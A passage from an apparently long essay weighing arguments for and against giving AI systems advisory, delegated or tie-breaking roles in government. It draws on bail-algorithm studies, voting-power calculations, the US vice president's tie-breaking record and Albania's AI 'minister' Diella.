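The public may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out people who organise against a technology once they decide that it threatens them. His historical comparisons are meant to illustrate such patterns and cannot show how likely resistance is, but there has been resistance recently. Several American jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition, and protesters have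 carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". Both cases concerned systems that visibly affected particular people, whereas the public would have little reason to protest if a minister stopped reading her papers.

### What each side expects to see

If the sceptics are right, officials will spend less time on each recommendation as the system improves, and they will catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. Agencies will let analysts go, and work will stop when the system is down. Aghion and Tirole suggest identifying who holds real authority by looking at who gets lobbied, so a developer who wants the clinic's land would start lobbying the system's supplier instead of the councillors. On a council where the AI votes only to break ties, ties might even become rarer as all four members came to follow its analysis.

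Those who expect limits to hold would look for evidence that officials still reject advice on the questions most important to those officials, even if they accept the rest with little scrutiny. The model allows for this, since a larger *B* makes checking more worthwhile, and a boss may save her overrides for important matters. They would also expect ministers with different priorities to keep reaching different decisions from the same advice, and a public failure to lead to tighter rules.

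A falling number of overrides fits both accounts. Suppose officials used to reject 12 recommendations in 100 and now reject four. If the system's bad recommendations also fell from 12 to four, the officials may be as careful as before. If it still makes 12, they now miss eight of them. Overrides could also fall because the system has learned to avoid proposals that officials reject, which means officials still influence it without overruling it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which recommendations were bad. One way is to plant a few mistakes and see whether anyone objects.

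## The cases for no role and for a larger one

Even a limit that held perfectly would have critics. Some people think AI should have no official part in public decisions. Others object that such a limit would stop an accurate system from correcting people's mistakes.

### Nobody to dismiss or punish

Opponents who argue from accountability believe that anyone who exercises public power should have to explain their decisions and lose something if those decisions were wrong. Since the threat of punishment cannot deter an AI system, they conclude that it should not exercise public power.

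A council can switch off an AI system more easily than a government can dismiss a judge, and this prevents further harm. But patients who lost their clinic may feel that nobody has been punished for the mistake. The usual answer is to hold the people who installed the system responsible, which is difficult when the supplier, a clerk and the council each contributed a little to it.

A less obvious gap opens when programmers turn rules into software. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that programmers routinely alter policy as they translate it into code, that courts may be unable to tell how far the code departs from the rule, and that last century's procedures cannot repair the resulting accountability problems. For instance, a rule that claimants must cooperate with the benefits office might become code that stops their payments after one missed appointment, even though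 no elected official chose that version. Citron wrote before language models, but they raise a similar problem, since somebody has to decide what an instruction to "serve the town's interests" means.

The accountability argument is strongest against delegated decisions, because no official approves each case. It is weaker against an advisory member, since a minister still signs the decision. Its force against a tie-only vote is harder to judge. If the AI system breaks a tie in favour of closing the clinic, two councillors also voted to close it, and the town can vote them out. But they can reply that they could not have closed it by themselves, and the system that cast the deciding vote never stands for election. The council could require the mayor to approve the system's vote under her own name, though the system would then be only an adviser.

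The argument also assumes that officials decide better when they fear for their jobs. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this on bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, perhaps because they expected less blame if they did. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. There was little change in how many released defendants misbehaved, so the threat of losing office doesn't seem to have improved the results. Judges who have to justify their decisions to a higher court, rather than to voters, might behave differently.

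### Reasons that people can examine

A government may owe people reasons for a decision even when the decision is correct. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) builds a case on this idea. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in decisions. He was more worried about opacity, meaning that people cannot follow how a system reaches its results, than about the secret collection of personal data, the focus of much of the debate at the time.

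He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces their chances of doing either. He concludes that such reliance threatens legitimacy, even if it improves results. He rejects judging a procedure by its results alone, because that could justify cruelty to a witness if it produced a more accurate verdict. But he also thinks a respectful procedure is not enough if it leads to clearly bad decisions.

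Danaher compares the danger to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whatever shelf has space. The workers know that this saves room, but they cannot find anything unless the software plans their route. He thinks such a general understanding is not enough when the state uses force. A taxpayer who learns only that a system picks out likely tax evaders has nothing to dispute. She needs to know which factors counted against her. Trade secrets, machine-learning methods that even their programmers struggle to interpret, and layers of interacting software make that information hard to provide.

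Requiring a human reviewer may not solve the problem, because the reviewer might not understand the system either. If only a few experts understand it, citizens would have to trust those experts instead. Danaher also doubts that giving everyone a personal AI helper would restore understanding, because in chess teams that pair a person with a computer, top players can be a disadvantage if they second-guess the computer too often.

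Language models can explain a recommendation in plain words, which helps the taxpayer if the explanation gives the reasons that actually produced the recommendation. If the model would have defended the opposite recommendation just as fluently, she still doesn't know what to challenge. Human officials sometimes hide their real reasons too, so an AI system doesn't have to be perfectly transparent to do better.

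A hearing should let people dispute the reasons for a decision, but Citron argues that they may not receive meaningful notice of those reasons and that hearing officers are prone to automation bias. She also argues that the cost-benefit test American law uses to decide how much procedure a person should get works badly for automated systems. Suppose investigating a benefits system would cost $200,000, and one claimant has wrongly lost $3,000. The investigation looks wasteful if only her case is considered, but if the same fault has cost 500 people the same amount, the total loss is $1.5 million.

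An advisory member can satisfy the demand for reasons if the minister understands the case for her decision and can defend it in public. If all she can say is that the system recommended it, the demand is not met, even though she formally made the decision. A delegated decision meets the demand only if the person affected can see and contest the factors behind it.

If the AI system votes only to break ties, the councillors will already have given reasons for both sides, but the public also needs to know why one side won. A coin toss would not explain that either, yet many people might accept one. One possible difference is that the AI system's vote, unlike a coin toss, depends on an assessment of which side is right about the clinic. The losing side can reasonably ask to check that assessment for mistakes.

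### What voters have agreed to

Opponents can also object that voters never chose to let a machine govern them. Taken literally, this objection would also rule out the unelected judges and central bankers that many countries have. Those officials hold power because elected bodies created their posts, and an elected council could create an AI seat in the same way.

A more persuasive version is about equality. Elections give each citizen the same say in who sits on the council, while an AI member adds a vote that no citizen cast and that its supplier may have shaped. This objection applies whether the AI has a full vote or a vote only in ties, but not if it only advises. A town could hold a referendum on either kind of vote. Consent would then cover only the system and the limit that voters had approved, so the council would need to ask them again if it later replaced the model or widened its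 role.

Danaher and Citron do not themselves call for a ban. Danaher thinks dismantling these systems could be wrong because they might, for example, help understaffed tax agencies find evaders. He sees most promise in combining human review with ways to improve people's understanding, though he doubts those improvements will arrive in time. Citron proposes an inquisitorial form of quality control, in which officials would have to investigate a system instead of relying on each claimant to prove it faulty.

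Opponents' arguments for giving AI no role support strict conditions on delegated decisions and raise real doubts about giving an AI a vote. Their case for excluding an AI adviser as well depends on the sceptics' prediction that ministers will stop checking its advice. Ministers who keep checking the advice can answer for the decision, explain it and face the voters.

### What human judgement costs in bail cases

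Supporters of a larger role for AI compare it with the people who decide now, whose decisions may also be inaccurate and hard to understand. Much of the supporters' evidence comes from bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on predicting what the defendant would do if released, and judges make millions of such decisions every year.

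In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of past bail decisions to build an algorithm that ranks defendants by risk, then simulated what would happen if courts used its ranking. Crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell along with other categories of crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

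These figures come from a simulation because the records cannot show whether a defendant whom the judge jailed would have committed a crime if released. Researchers cannot simply assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have jailed him for something not in the records, such as a threat he made in court.

One way around the gap is to compare lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because courts often assign cases almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people in 100 and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. They know how the remaining 80 behaved and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues used this random assignment along with other statistical methods.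 Their results are strong evidence that judges could do better, but the estimated size of the improvement depends on the methods used to fill the gap.

### Whether overrides improve the decision

An algorithm that beats a judge working alone might still do worse than a judge who can see its score and correct it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, which they could reject for any reason.

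A strict judge can keep misconduct low by jailing more people, so the researchers compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. To estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved, they looked at judges who released nearly everyone up to a given risk score, then extrapolated to a judge who released them all.

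On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release.

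Estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm. The good judges are also similar to the rest in age, politics and experience, although fewer of them used to work in law enforcement. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would probably improve decisions on average, but it would lose the benefit of a skilled judge noticing something important in some cases. Training might preserve more of that skill, for example by teaching judges to consider whether a defendant can afford the bail they set.

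Judges who appear to make mistakes may instead want something other than what the algorithm predicts. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test to separate real prediction mistakes from such differences. It estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the 90 percent figure, which comes from a direct comparison with an algorithm, but it is a more cautious basis for policy.

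Bail judges also have unusually little time to learn anything beyond the algorithm's data. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Four councillors who spend months on a clinic can visit it, question its doctors and hear from patients. The councillors might still misjudge what they learn, but bail judges' poor overrides are only weak evidence of that.

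### The legal and democratic case for delegation

Advocates of a larger role also have a legal argument. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) examined American agencies' use of machine learning to decide individual cases and to write rules. They concluded, by their own summary elsewhere, that government uses of AI fit well within existing legal frameworks. If they are right, an agency could delegate much more than advice to AI without waiting for new law, though not every such delegation would be wise.

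Coglianese (2021) goes further in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggesting that algorithms might follow the wishes of democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, because of their mathematical properties. An official can quietly favour a friend or pursue her own policy, but programmers must give a conventional algorithm an exact goal, which others can inspect if the agency publishes it. This advantage is smaller for language models, because officials usually instruct them in ordinary language that leaves room for interpretation.

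Delegation might be fairer as well. Danaher discusses an argument by the legal scholar Zarsky that automation can protect minorities by reducing the discretion of biased officials. Zarsky suggests that some unease about automation comes from a majority that benefits from human bias. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, since programmers can build the same bias into the software, but he thinks careful design could reduce it.

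Even so, Coglianese and Lehr recommend that agencies keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public. A woman who has lost her benefits may need someone to listen to her, even if the system calculated her payment correctly.

### What a prediction leaves out

The main objection to the accuracy argument is that predicting an outcome is only part of making a public decision. In the simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, a city could use the algorithm to reduce crime or to jail fewer people, and it would still have to choose between these goals if the predictions were more accurate.

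People can also disagree about which outcomes are worse. Suppose one defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing a court date, and another has a 5 percent chance of committing a violent assault. An algorithm that predicts any kind of misconduct would rank the first as the greater risk. If an assault is ten times as bad as a missed date, the expected harm is 0.3 for the first defendant and 0.5 for the second, so a judge who jails only the second may be choosing correctly. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by analyzing different kinds of misconduct separately and weighting them by their social cost. The results were similar, so disagreement about which misconduct is worse probably doesn't explain the judges' poor performance.

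But bail law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, which makes it harder to compare them fairly with an algorithm. Most council decisions resemble sentencing in this respect, because no law tells councillors how to weigh a clinic against lower taxes.

A system can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Courts usually learn about new crimes through arrests, and police make more arrests where they patrol more. A system that predicts arrests perfectly could therefore rate a man from a heavily policed street as more dangerous than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere. A system might also correctly forecast that few patients will visit the clinic next year and recommend closing it, when they stay away because the council cut their bus.

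The case for delegation is therefore strongest where officials make the same kind of decision many times, agree on its goal and can check the result later. In those cases, a limit that lets every official overrule the system may do more harm than good. The bail studies provide very little support for giving AI a full vote in cabinet, where ministers are still arguing about the goals.

### What the public accepts

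Public opinion matters to both sides because opponents of any role for AI appeal to consent, and advocates of a larger role would need voters to tolerate it. In a study published in 2025, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. They asked about AI helping members of parliament make better decisions, and about AI or robots making decisions in their place. People in both countries were generally cautious but supported help more than replacement. Opposition to replacement was especially strong in Britain. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article about the surveys, describes people as open to AI as a tool but "deeply resistant" to handing over democratic decisions.

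The wording may have widened the difference. Saying that AI would help politicians make "better" decisions implies that it works, while the word "robots" may suggest a machine sitting in parliament. Still, the results give little support to either side, because many people distinguish between advice and control.

The older IE University poll, in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing some politicians, seems to point the other way, but its question was different. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *More than half of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI*, researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Someone who simply wanted fewer politicians might have said yes.

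Support also varied widely between European countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reported that most people in Britain opposed the idea, as did 56 percent in the Netherlands and 54 percent in Germany. If the sample was spread evenly, each country had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so German opinion could easily have been evenly split. The poll also predates the public's experience of chatbots, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

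These questions cover advice and replacement but leave out an AI vote that counts only in ties. People who accept an AI adviser might see a tiebreaker as a modest addition or as the point where a machine starts to govern. A council considering a tiebreaker could ask its own residents, using a real decision such as the clinic and stating who could later widen the system's role.

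## How much power a vote only in ties carries

An AI tiebreaker's power on a council depends on how often its vote would change a result. Many councils seldom tie, but an ordinary councillor's vote seldom changes the result either, because most motions pass or fail by more than one vote. On a council of four where everyone votes, a standard measure of voting power gives the AI system's vote the same value as each councillor's.

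### The chance of being decisive

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes. No member can win alone and any two can win together, so the member with 15 percent is as powerful as the member with 48.

*Banzhaf power* is the probability that a voter is decisive when every other vote is an independent coin toss. Councillors don't vote this way, but the assumption allows voting rules to be compared before anyone knows what the motions will be or who will support them.

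When all members of a council with an even number of members, *n*, vote yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of votes. C(*n*, *n*/2) of these are ties, because that is the number of ways to choose half of the members to vote yes. The tiebreaker is decisive only in a tie, so if all combinations are equally likely, its power is C(*n*, *n*/2)/2ⁿ. With four members, that is 6/16, or 37.5 percent.

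A councillor can affect the result only if the other three split two to one, which has probability 6/8. She can then join the two and settle the question, or join the one and create a tie, which the AI system breaks. Her choice therefore changes the result only if the AI system would vote against the two. That happens half the time, so her power is also 37.5 percent. The same argument works for any even *n*, because the other members split as closely as they can in C(*n*, *n*/2) of 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, and halving that proportion gives the tiebreaker's figure.

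The two figures match because when an even number of votes are cast without a tie, one side wins by at least two, which one more vote cannot overturn. If the town gave its AI system a full vote, as Kazakhstan's wealth fund gave SKAI, no result would change, so limiting the system to ties does not reduce its power over results.

A council with an odd number of members can tie only if someone doesn't vote, so the tiebreaker has no power when everyone votes. Suppose a council has five members, each absent 10 percent of the time, independently, and needs three present to vote. Exactly four attend with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.328. They tie in 37.5 percent of those cases, so the tiebreaker decides the outcome about 12 percent of the time.

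| Members voting | Tiebreaker is decisive | Each member is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Four, all present | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Six, all present | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| 100, all present | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Five, all present | 0% | 37.5% |
| Five, each absent 10% of the time | 12.3% | 38.0% when present |
| Four or five, equally likely | 18.75% | 37.5% |

A tiebreaker's power shrinks roughly with the square root of the body's size, so a tiebreaker on a council with four times as many members has about half the power.

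### Why other calculations give the tiebreaker less

The economist David Friedman, in *The VP and the Power of Tie Breaking*, concludes that the vice president of the United States, who votes in the Senate only to break ties, has half the voting power of a senator. He assumes that without a given senator's vote, a motion is equally likely to lose by one, to tie or to win by one, and calls each probability *p*. A senator's vote for the motion changes the result if it turns a one-vote loss into a tie and the vice president supports the motion, or if it turns a tie into a win and the vice president would have opposed the motion. Each case has probability *p*/2, for a total of *p*. A tied motion fails without the vice president's vote, so he changes the result only when there is a tie and he supports the motion, which has probability *p*/2.

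Friedman's arithmetic is right, but his result depends mostly on his assumption. If everyone votes in a body of fixed size, those three results cannot all be possible. Setting one senator aside leaves either an odd number of voters, who cannot tie, or an even number, who cannot split by one. His assumption therefore amounts to treating the body as equally likely to have an odd or an even number of voters. The tiebreaker then has as much power as a member half the time and none otherwise, which averages to half a member's power. The last row of the table shows the same thing on a small council. His answer suits a chamber with unpredictable attendance, but not a full Senate, which always has an even 100 voters.

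His point that a tied motion fails anyway also matters to a town deciding whether to create the seat. If four councillors vote at random and ties fail, 5 motions in 16 pass, or about 31 percent. With an AI tiebreaker that also votes at random, 50 percent pass. The new seat can change a result only by passing a motion that would otherwise have failed. A town might want that, but it would make closing a clinic easier as well as opening one.

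*Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers, 2017) also ranks the vice president below a senator, for a different reason. Its model has 537 players: the president, the vice president, 100 senators and 435 representatives. A bill can pass with the president's signature and a majority in each chamber, with the vice president breaking Senate ties, or without the signature if 67 senators and 290 representatives vote for it.

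When the president signs a bill, the vice president and any given senator are decisive in equally many cases, just like the AI system and the councillors. But a senator can also cast the sixty-seventh vote to override a veto, which a vice president who votes only at 50–50 can never do. Because the senator has these extra chances to be decisive, no standard index can put the vice president ahead. Banzhaf power and the Shapley-Shubik index, another common measure, both rank the president first, followed by a senator, the vice president, and a representative.

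The senator ranks above the vice president, but the gap is tiny if every vote is a coin toss. Each is decisive on about 2 percent of bills, which is the 8 percent chance of an even split multiplied by the one-half chance of a House majority and the one-half chance of a signature. The senator can also be decisive in a veto override, but that requires at least 290 of 435 House coins to come up yes, which is so unlikely that it adds less than a trillionth to the senator's figure. Real representatives vote in parties and sometimes do override vetoes, so the senator's advantage is larger in practice. For a council, Powers's result means that a tie-only vote is weaker than a full one wherever some decisions need more than a bare majority.

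### When members vote in blocs

Treating votes as coin tosses is a fair starting point for comparing rules, but it can be very inaccurate for a particular council. Napel notes that it rules out shared biases and any dependence between voters. Two changes to the four-member council show how much this matters. In the first, the councillors mostly agree, and each votes yes on a typical motion with probability 0.9. In the second, they form two opposed pairs, and each councillor votes for their pair's position with probability 0.9.

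| How the four councillors vote | Share of motions that tie |
|---|---|
| Each supports a typical motion with probability 0.9 | 5% |
| Independent coin tosses | 37.5% |
| Two opposed pairs, each member loyal 90% of the time | 69% |
| Two opposed pairs that never break ranks | 100% |

The written rule is the same in every row. With two pairs that always vote together, the AI system would settle every question on which the pairs disagree. Any councillor on the winning side could still reverse the result by switching sides, so each has as much formal power as before, but none uses it. A tiebreaker could have ended up governing in a council like Flint's, whose two factions missed the deadline for a budget, and such councils are also the most likely to want one.

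If the AI system reliably favoured one pair, perhaps because of how the supplier wrote its instructions, that pair would in effect hold a permanent majority. If the system favoured neither pair, both would have a reason to write their motions to suit it, so its preferences would affect the contents of motions before anyone voted.

### The vice president's record

The best-known tie-only vote is the U.S. vice president's, and how often it is used depends heavily on how the parties divide the Senate's seats. Vice presidents had cast 309 tie-breaking votes by 14 January 2026, at an uneven rate, under a clause that has not changed since 1789. Kamala Harris cast a record 33, including 26 in 2021 and 2022, when the Senate was split 50–50, according to the U.S. Senate's *Officially Recorded Occasions When Vice Presidents Have Voted to Break Tie Votes*. Joe Biden cast none in eight years. John Nance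 Garner cast three in eight years, during which his party never held fewer than 59 of the 96 seats, according to the Wilson Center's *Vice President's Role in Senate Is Occasionally Critical*.

A vote that counts only in ties can decide major legislation. Of Kamala Harris's first 31 tie-breaking votes as vice president, 25 were on judges and administration officials and six were on the American Rescue Plan Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, according to Ballotpedia's *Kamala Harris (D) ties for most tie-breaking votes* (2023). Those two acts were among the largest spending laws of the decade, so the six votes probably mattered more than the other 25 combined. On 1 July 2025 the Senate split 50–50 on President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed because Vice President JD Vance voted yes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025).

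The vice president shares the credit or blame for such results. In January 2026, Vance broke a 50–50 tie to block a resolution that would have limited Trump's military action in Venezuela. According to *Vance breaks tie to block Venezuelan war powers bill* (Mosack, 2026), two Republican senators who had backed the measure had just changed sides. If either had kept supporting it, there would have been no tie and Vance could not have voted.

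Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* reported that Democrats won 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. From January 2027, a full Senate that otherwise votes by party will tie only if six Democrats cross over. The vice president's Banzhaf power won't change, because the rule and the number of seats are the same, but his vote will probably matter far less. The reverse could happen in a town that adopts an AI tiebreaker while its councillors get along. After one election, the system could be deciding most contested questions.

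Counting tie-breaking votes can also understate the seat's influence. In early 2001 the Senate was split 50–50, and Vice President Dick Cheney's vote gave Republicans control of the chamber's organisation from January until one senator left the party in June. The Wilson Center counts only two tie-breaking votes by Cheney in that period. On a divided council, two members who could rely on the AI system's vote might use a single tie to elect the chair, who could then keep the other two members' motions off the agenda for a year.

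### Ties that members make on purpose

Politicians who know that someone will break a tie can arrange one or avoid one. When the party opposed to the president controls the Senate, its leaders have usually held back votes that might tie, according to GBH's *Pence Becomes First VP To Break Senate Tie Over Cabinet Nomination* (2017). This is why Dan Quayle never cast a tie-breaking vote as vice president. His power to break ties still kept some proposals from reaching a vote.

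GBH reports that other leaders instead forced ties so that the vice president would have to cast an unpopular vote on the president's behalf. Senators can also create a tie by abstaining. In 1832, just enough of Vice President John Calhoun's supporters abstained to produce a tie on President Jackson's choice of minister to Britain, and Calhoun then voted against the nominee.

An AI tiebreaker would make the tactic more attractive. Suppose three members of a five-member council want to close the clinic and two don't. If all three vote to close it, the motion passes 3–2 and each has to defend that vote to the clinic's patients. If one abstains, the vote is 2–2 and the AI system decides. If it votes to close, the abstainer gets the result she wanted and can tell voters she never supported it. Some of the blame would fall on a system that, unlike a vice president, is not elected.

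The abstainer takes a risk, since the motion fails if the AI system votes no. A human tiebreaker can be hard to predict or can change his mind. But if the councillors use the same model in their own offices, one of them could ask it the question the night before and get a good idea of how the system will vote. Making the system's votes consistent, which most people would want, also makes it safer to plan a tie.

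A four-to-one majority can also do this by having three of its members abstain, but that would be hard to pass off as an accident. The danger is greatest on close votes, where one absence is enough. The minority can also exploit absences by pressing for a vote on a day when a member of the majority is away.

### Designs that keep the power small

An odd number of members is the simplest way to prevent ties, as long as everyone votes. A five-member council could also require three yes votes to pass any motion, even when members are absent or abstain. A motion that split the council 2–2 would then fail instead of going to the AI system. Under that rule the system would never vote, which suggests that a council with an odd number of seats has little need for a tiebreaker.

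Councils with an even number of members can let a tied motion fail until one side persuades another member. The Senate can do the same, because the vice president does not have to vote and the presiding officer can declare a tied proposition lost, according to the R Street Institute's *The Vice President's Tie-Breaking Votes*. A council could also require its AI system to vote for the status quo, much as the Speaker of the House of Commons does by convention once debate is over. But a system that must always vote no has no discretion, and a rule that tied motions fail would achieve the same result more simply.

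The default doesn't work when a council has to choose something, such as a budget before a legal deadline or one of two bids for a contract it has promised to award. The town could let the AI system break ties only on these motions. If they made up one motion in ten and were no more likely to tie than the rest, the system's power over all motions would fall from 37.5 percent to 3.75 percent. The system could still decide a tied budget vote, however, so the town might prefer to extend last year's budget for a month and keep negotiating.

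The third protection is to exclude some subjects from the AI system's vote. A charter could bar the system from voting on appointments, for example, or on the closure of public services. It should certainly bar the system from voting on its own role. Otherwise, two councillors who want to give it a full vote on everything, or to renew its supplier's contract, could get their way with the system's vote.

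Someone has to decide whether a motion falls under an excluded subject, and people can disagree about that. For example, cutting the bus that brings patients to the clinic could have the same effect as a motion to close the clinic. Requiring a larger majority avoids some of these disputes, because a motion that needs three votes fails on a 2–2 vote without going to a tiebreaker.

That protection lasts only as long as the requirement for a larger majority does. Opponents of a cabinet nominee could once filibuster, which raised the threshold in the Senate to 60 votes and made a 50–50 split a defeat. Democrats abolished the 60-vote requirement for such nominees in 2013 because Republicans were blocking judicial nominees. In February 2017 two Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing Betsy DeVos as education secretary, the Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Mike Pence broke the tie to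 confirm her. According to GBH, this was the first time a vice president's vote had decided a cabinet confirmation. The clause that limits the vice president to voting in ties had not changed. A town that wants to keep the power of its AI seat small therefore has to watch its other voting rules, including how many votes each kind of motion needs.

### Influence before the vote

None of these calculations includes persuasion. Napel points out that alliances, friendships and rhetorical skill can outweigh the voting rule in an actual decision. John Adams, the first vice president, broke 29 ties and also joined in the Senate's debates. One senator complained in his diary that Adams had "harangued us from the chair" for forty minutes, according to the Wilson Center. The senators eventually threatened a motion to silence him, and he then kept mostly to procedure. They evidently thought his speeches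 needed a limit even though he could vote only in ties.

An AI system's advice can affect a council's decisions nearly as much as a tiebreaking vote. Suppose the system favours a motion, a tied motion fails, and each of four councillors would otherwise toss a coin. Without the system, the motion passes 31 percent of the time. If the system breaks ties but gives no advice, the motion passes 69 percent of the time. If the system has no vote but circulates an analysis that raises each councillor's chance of voting yes from 50 to 70 percent, the motion passes 65 percent of the time.

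When the AI system both provides the analysis and votes in ties, the motion passes 92 percent of the time. The councillors tie on only 26 percent of motions, down from 37.5 percent, because the analysis has persuaded many of them before they vote. Someone who counted only the ties would conclude that the system had become less important. To keep its influence close to what people would expect from a tie-breaking vote, the council would have to withhold the analysis until after a tie, and so do without the advice on all other motions.

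## What happened to AI systems given official seats

There is no known trial of an AI that votes only to break ties, so the evidence about official seats comes from Albania's AI minister, the AI director of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund and the AI adviser to the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates. The announcements of these roles received far more attention than what followed, including the legal texts, each system's work and the people who run it.

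### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people find documents and deal with agencies. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, according to *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would award all public tenders.

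On 15 September President Bajram Begaj issued a decree approving a cabinet of 16 members, which did not include Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Article 2 of the decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW reported that Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, and the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj said that an AI minister had no basis in the constitution. The decree may have avoided a direct conflict by not making Diella a member. If so, Diella is legally a project under the prime minister's authority, and its title of minister brings no vote in cabinet.

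Article 2 only partly settles who would answer for a mistake. Responsibility for a system's "functioning" might mean keeping it online, or answering to a builder who lost a contract because of a bad recommendation.

Three days after the decree, Rama used part of his time in parliament to show a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said it was constitutional though not human. Opposition members banged their fists on desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. The video evidently affected politics that day, but it doesn't show that the system behind it decided anything, because a person may have written the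 script.

Rama's promise about tenders also became smaller once there was a plan. According to McCarthy Tétrault, Diella would help at four stages:

1. drafting the terms of reference, which describe what the government wants to buy;
2. specifying which companies are eligible to bid;
3. setting a price limit;
4. checking that the bidders' documents are complete and valid.

A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage. Choosing the winner is not on the list.

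But these early stages can decide who wins. Suppose a ministry wants to build a clinic and Diella proposes that bidders must have built three hospitals in the past five years. If only one company qualifies, it has effectively won before anyone bids. The expert could remove the requirement, but would first have to notice its effect. Under this plan, Diella could have considerable real authority over contracts it never formally awards.

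Accounts differ on whether Diella has done any of this work. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot" in October 2025. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports him saying the following February that there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Yet the news site Charter97 reported that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations had credited Diella in December 2025 with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Both accounts could be true if Diella had helped officials with paperwork. However, Charter97's short summary gives no figures and names no tenders, and in August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews. Rama was then saying that it would eventually help evaluate bids, which is hard to reconcile with the claim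 that it was already improving decisions months earlier.

The agency that runs Diella also runs the state's databases and much of its other software. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had also charged two owners of technology companies. They had not indicted anyone, and the investigation was continuing.

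IntelliNews, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone corrupted the system, though it shows that the system's operators might be corrupt.

Diella's promotion also led to a lawsuit. The actor Anila Bisha had agreed in December 2024 to let the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year. She says nobody told her they would be used for a minister, and she is suing for €1 million. The government says the claim has no basis. The administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). The lawsuit concerns personal data, not Diella's power over tenders, but it shows that a system can be given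 a new purpose before anyone has settled whether the original permission covers it.

In September 2026, a year after the announcement, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Diella did not transfer sovereignty from people to machines. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that every decision affecting the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person behind it. The software minister he had promised, which would award every tender, would not meet these requirements.

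Diella's influence could grow in parliament instead. In October 2025 Rama announced 83 AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party, due by the end of 2026. They would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses during debates. The assistants would have no vote, but if they all run on one model, dozens of members could receive much the same suggestion in the same debate. They might then affect more of parliament's work than Diella does as minister.

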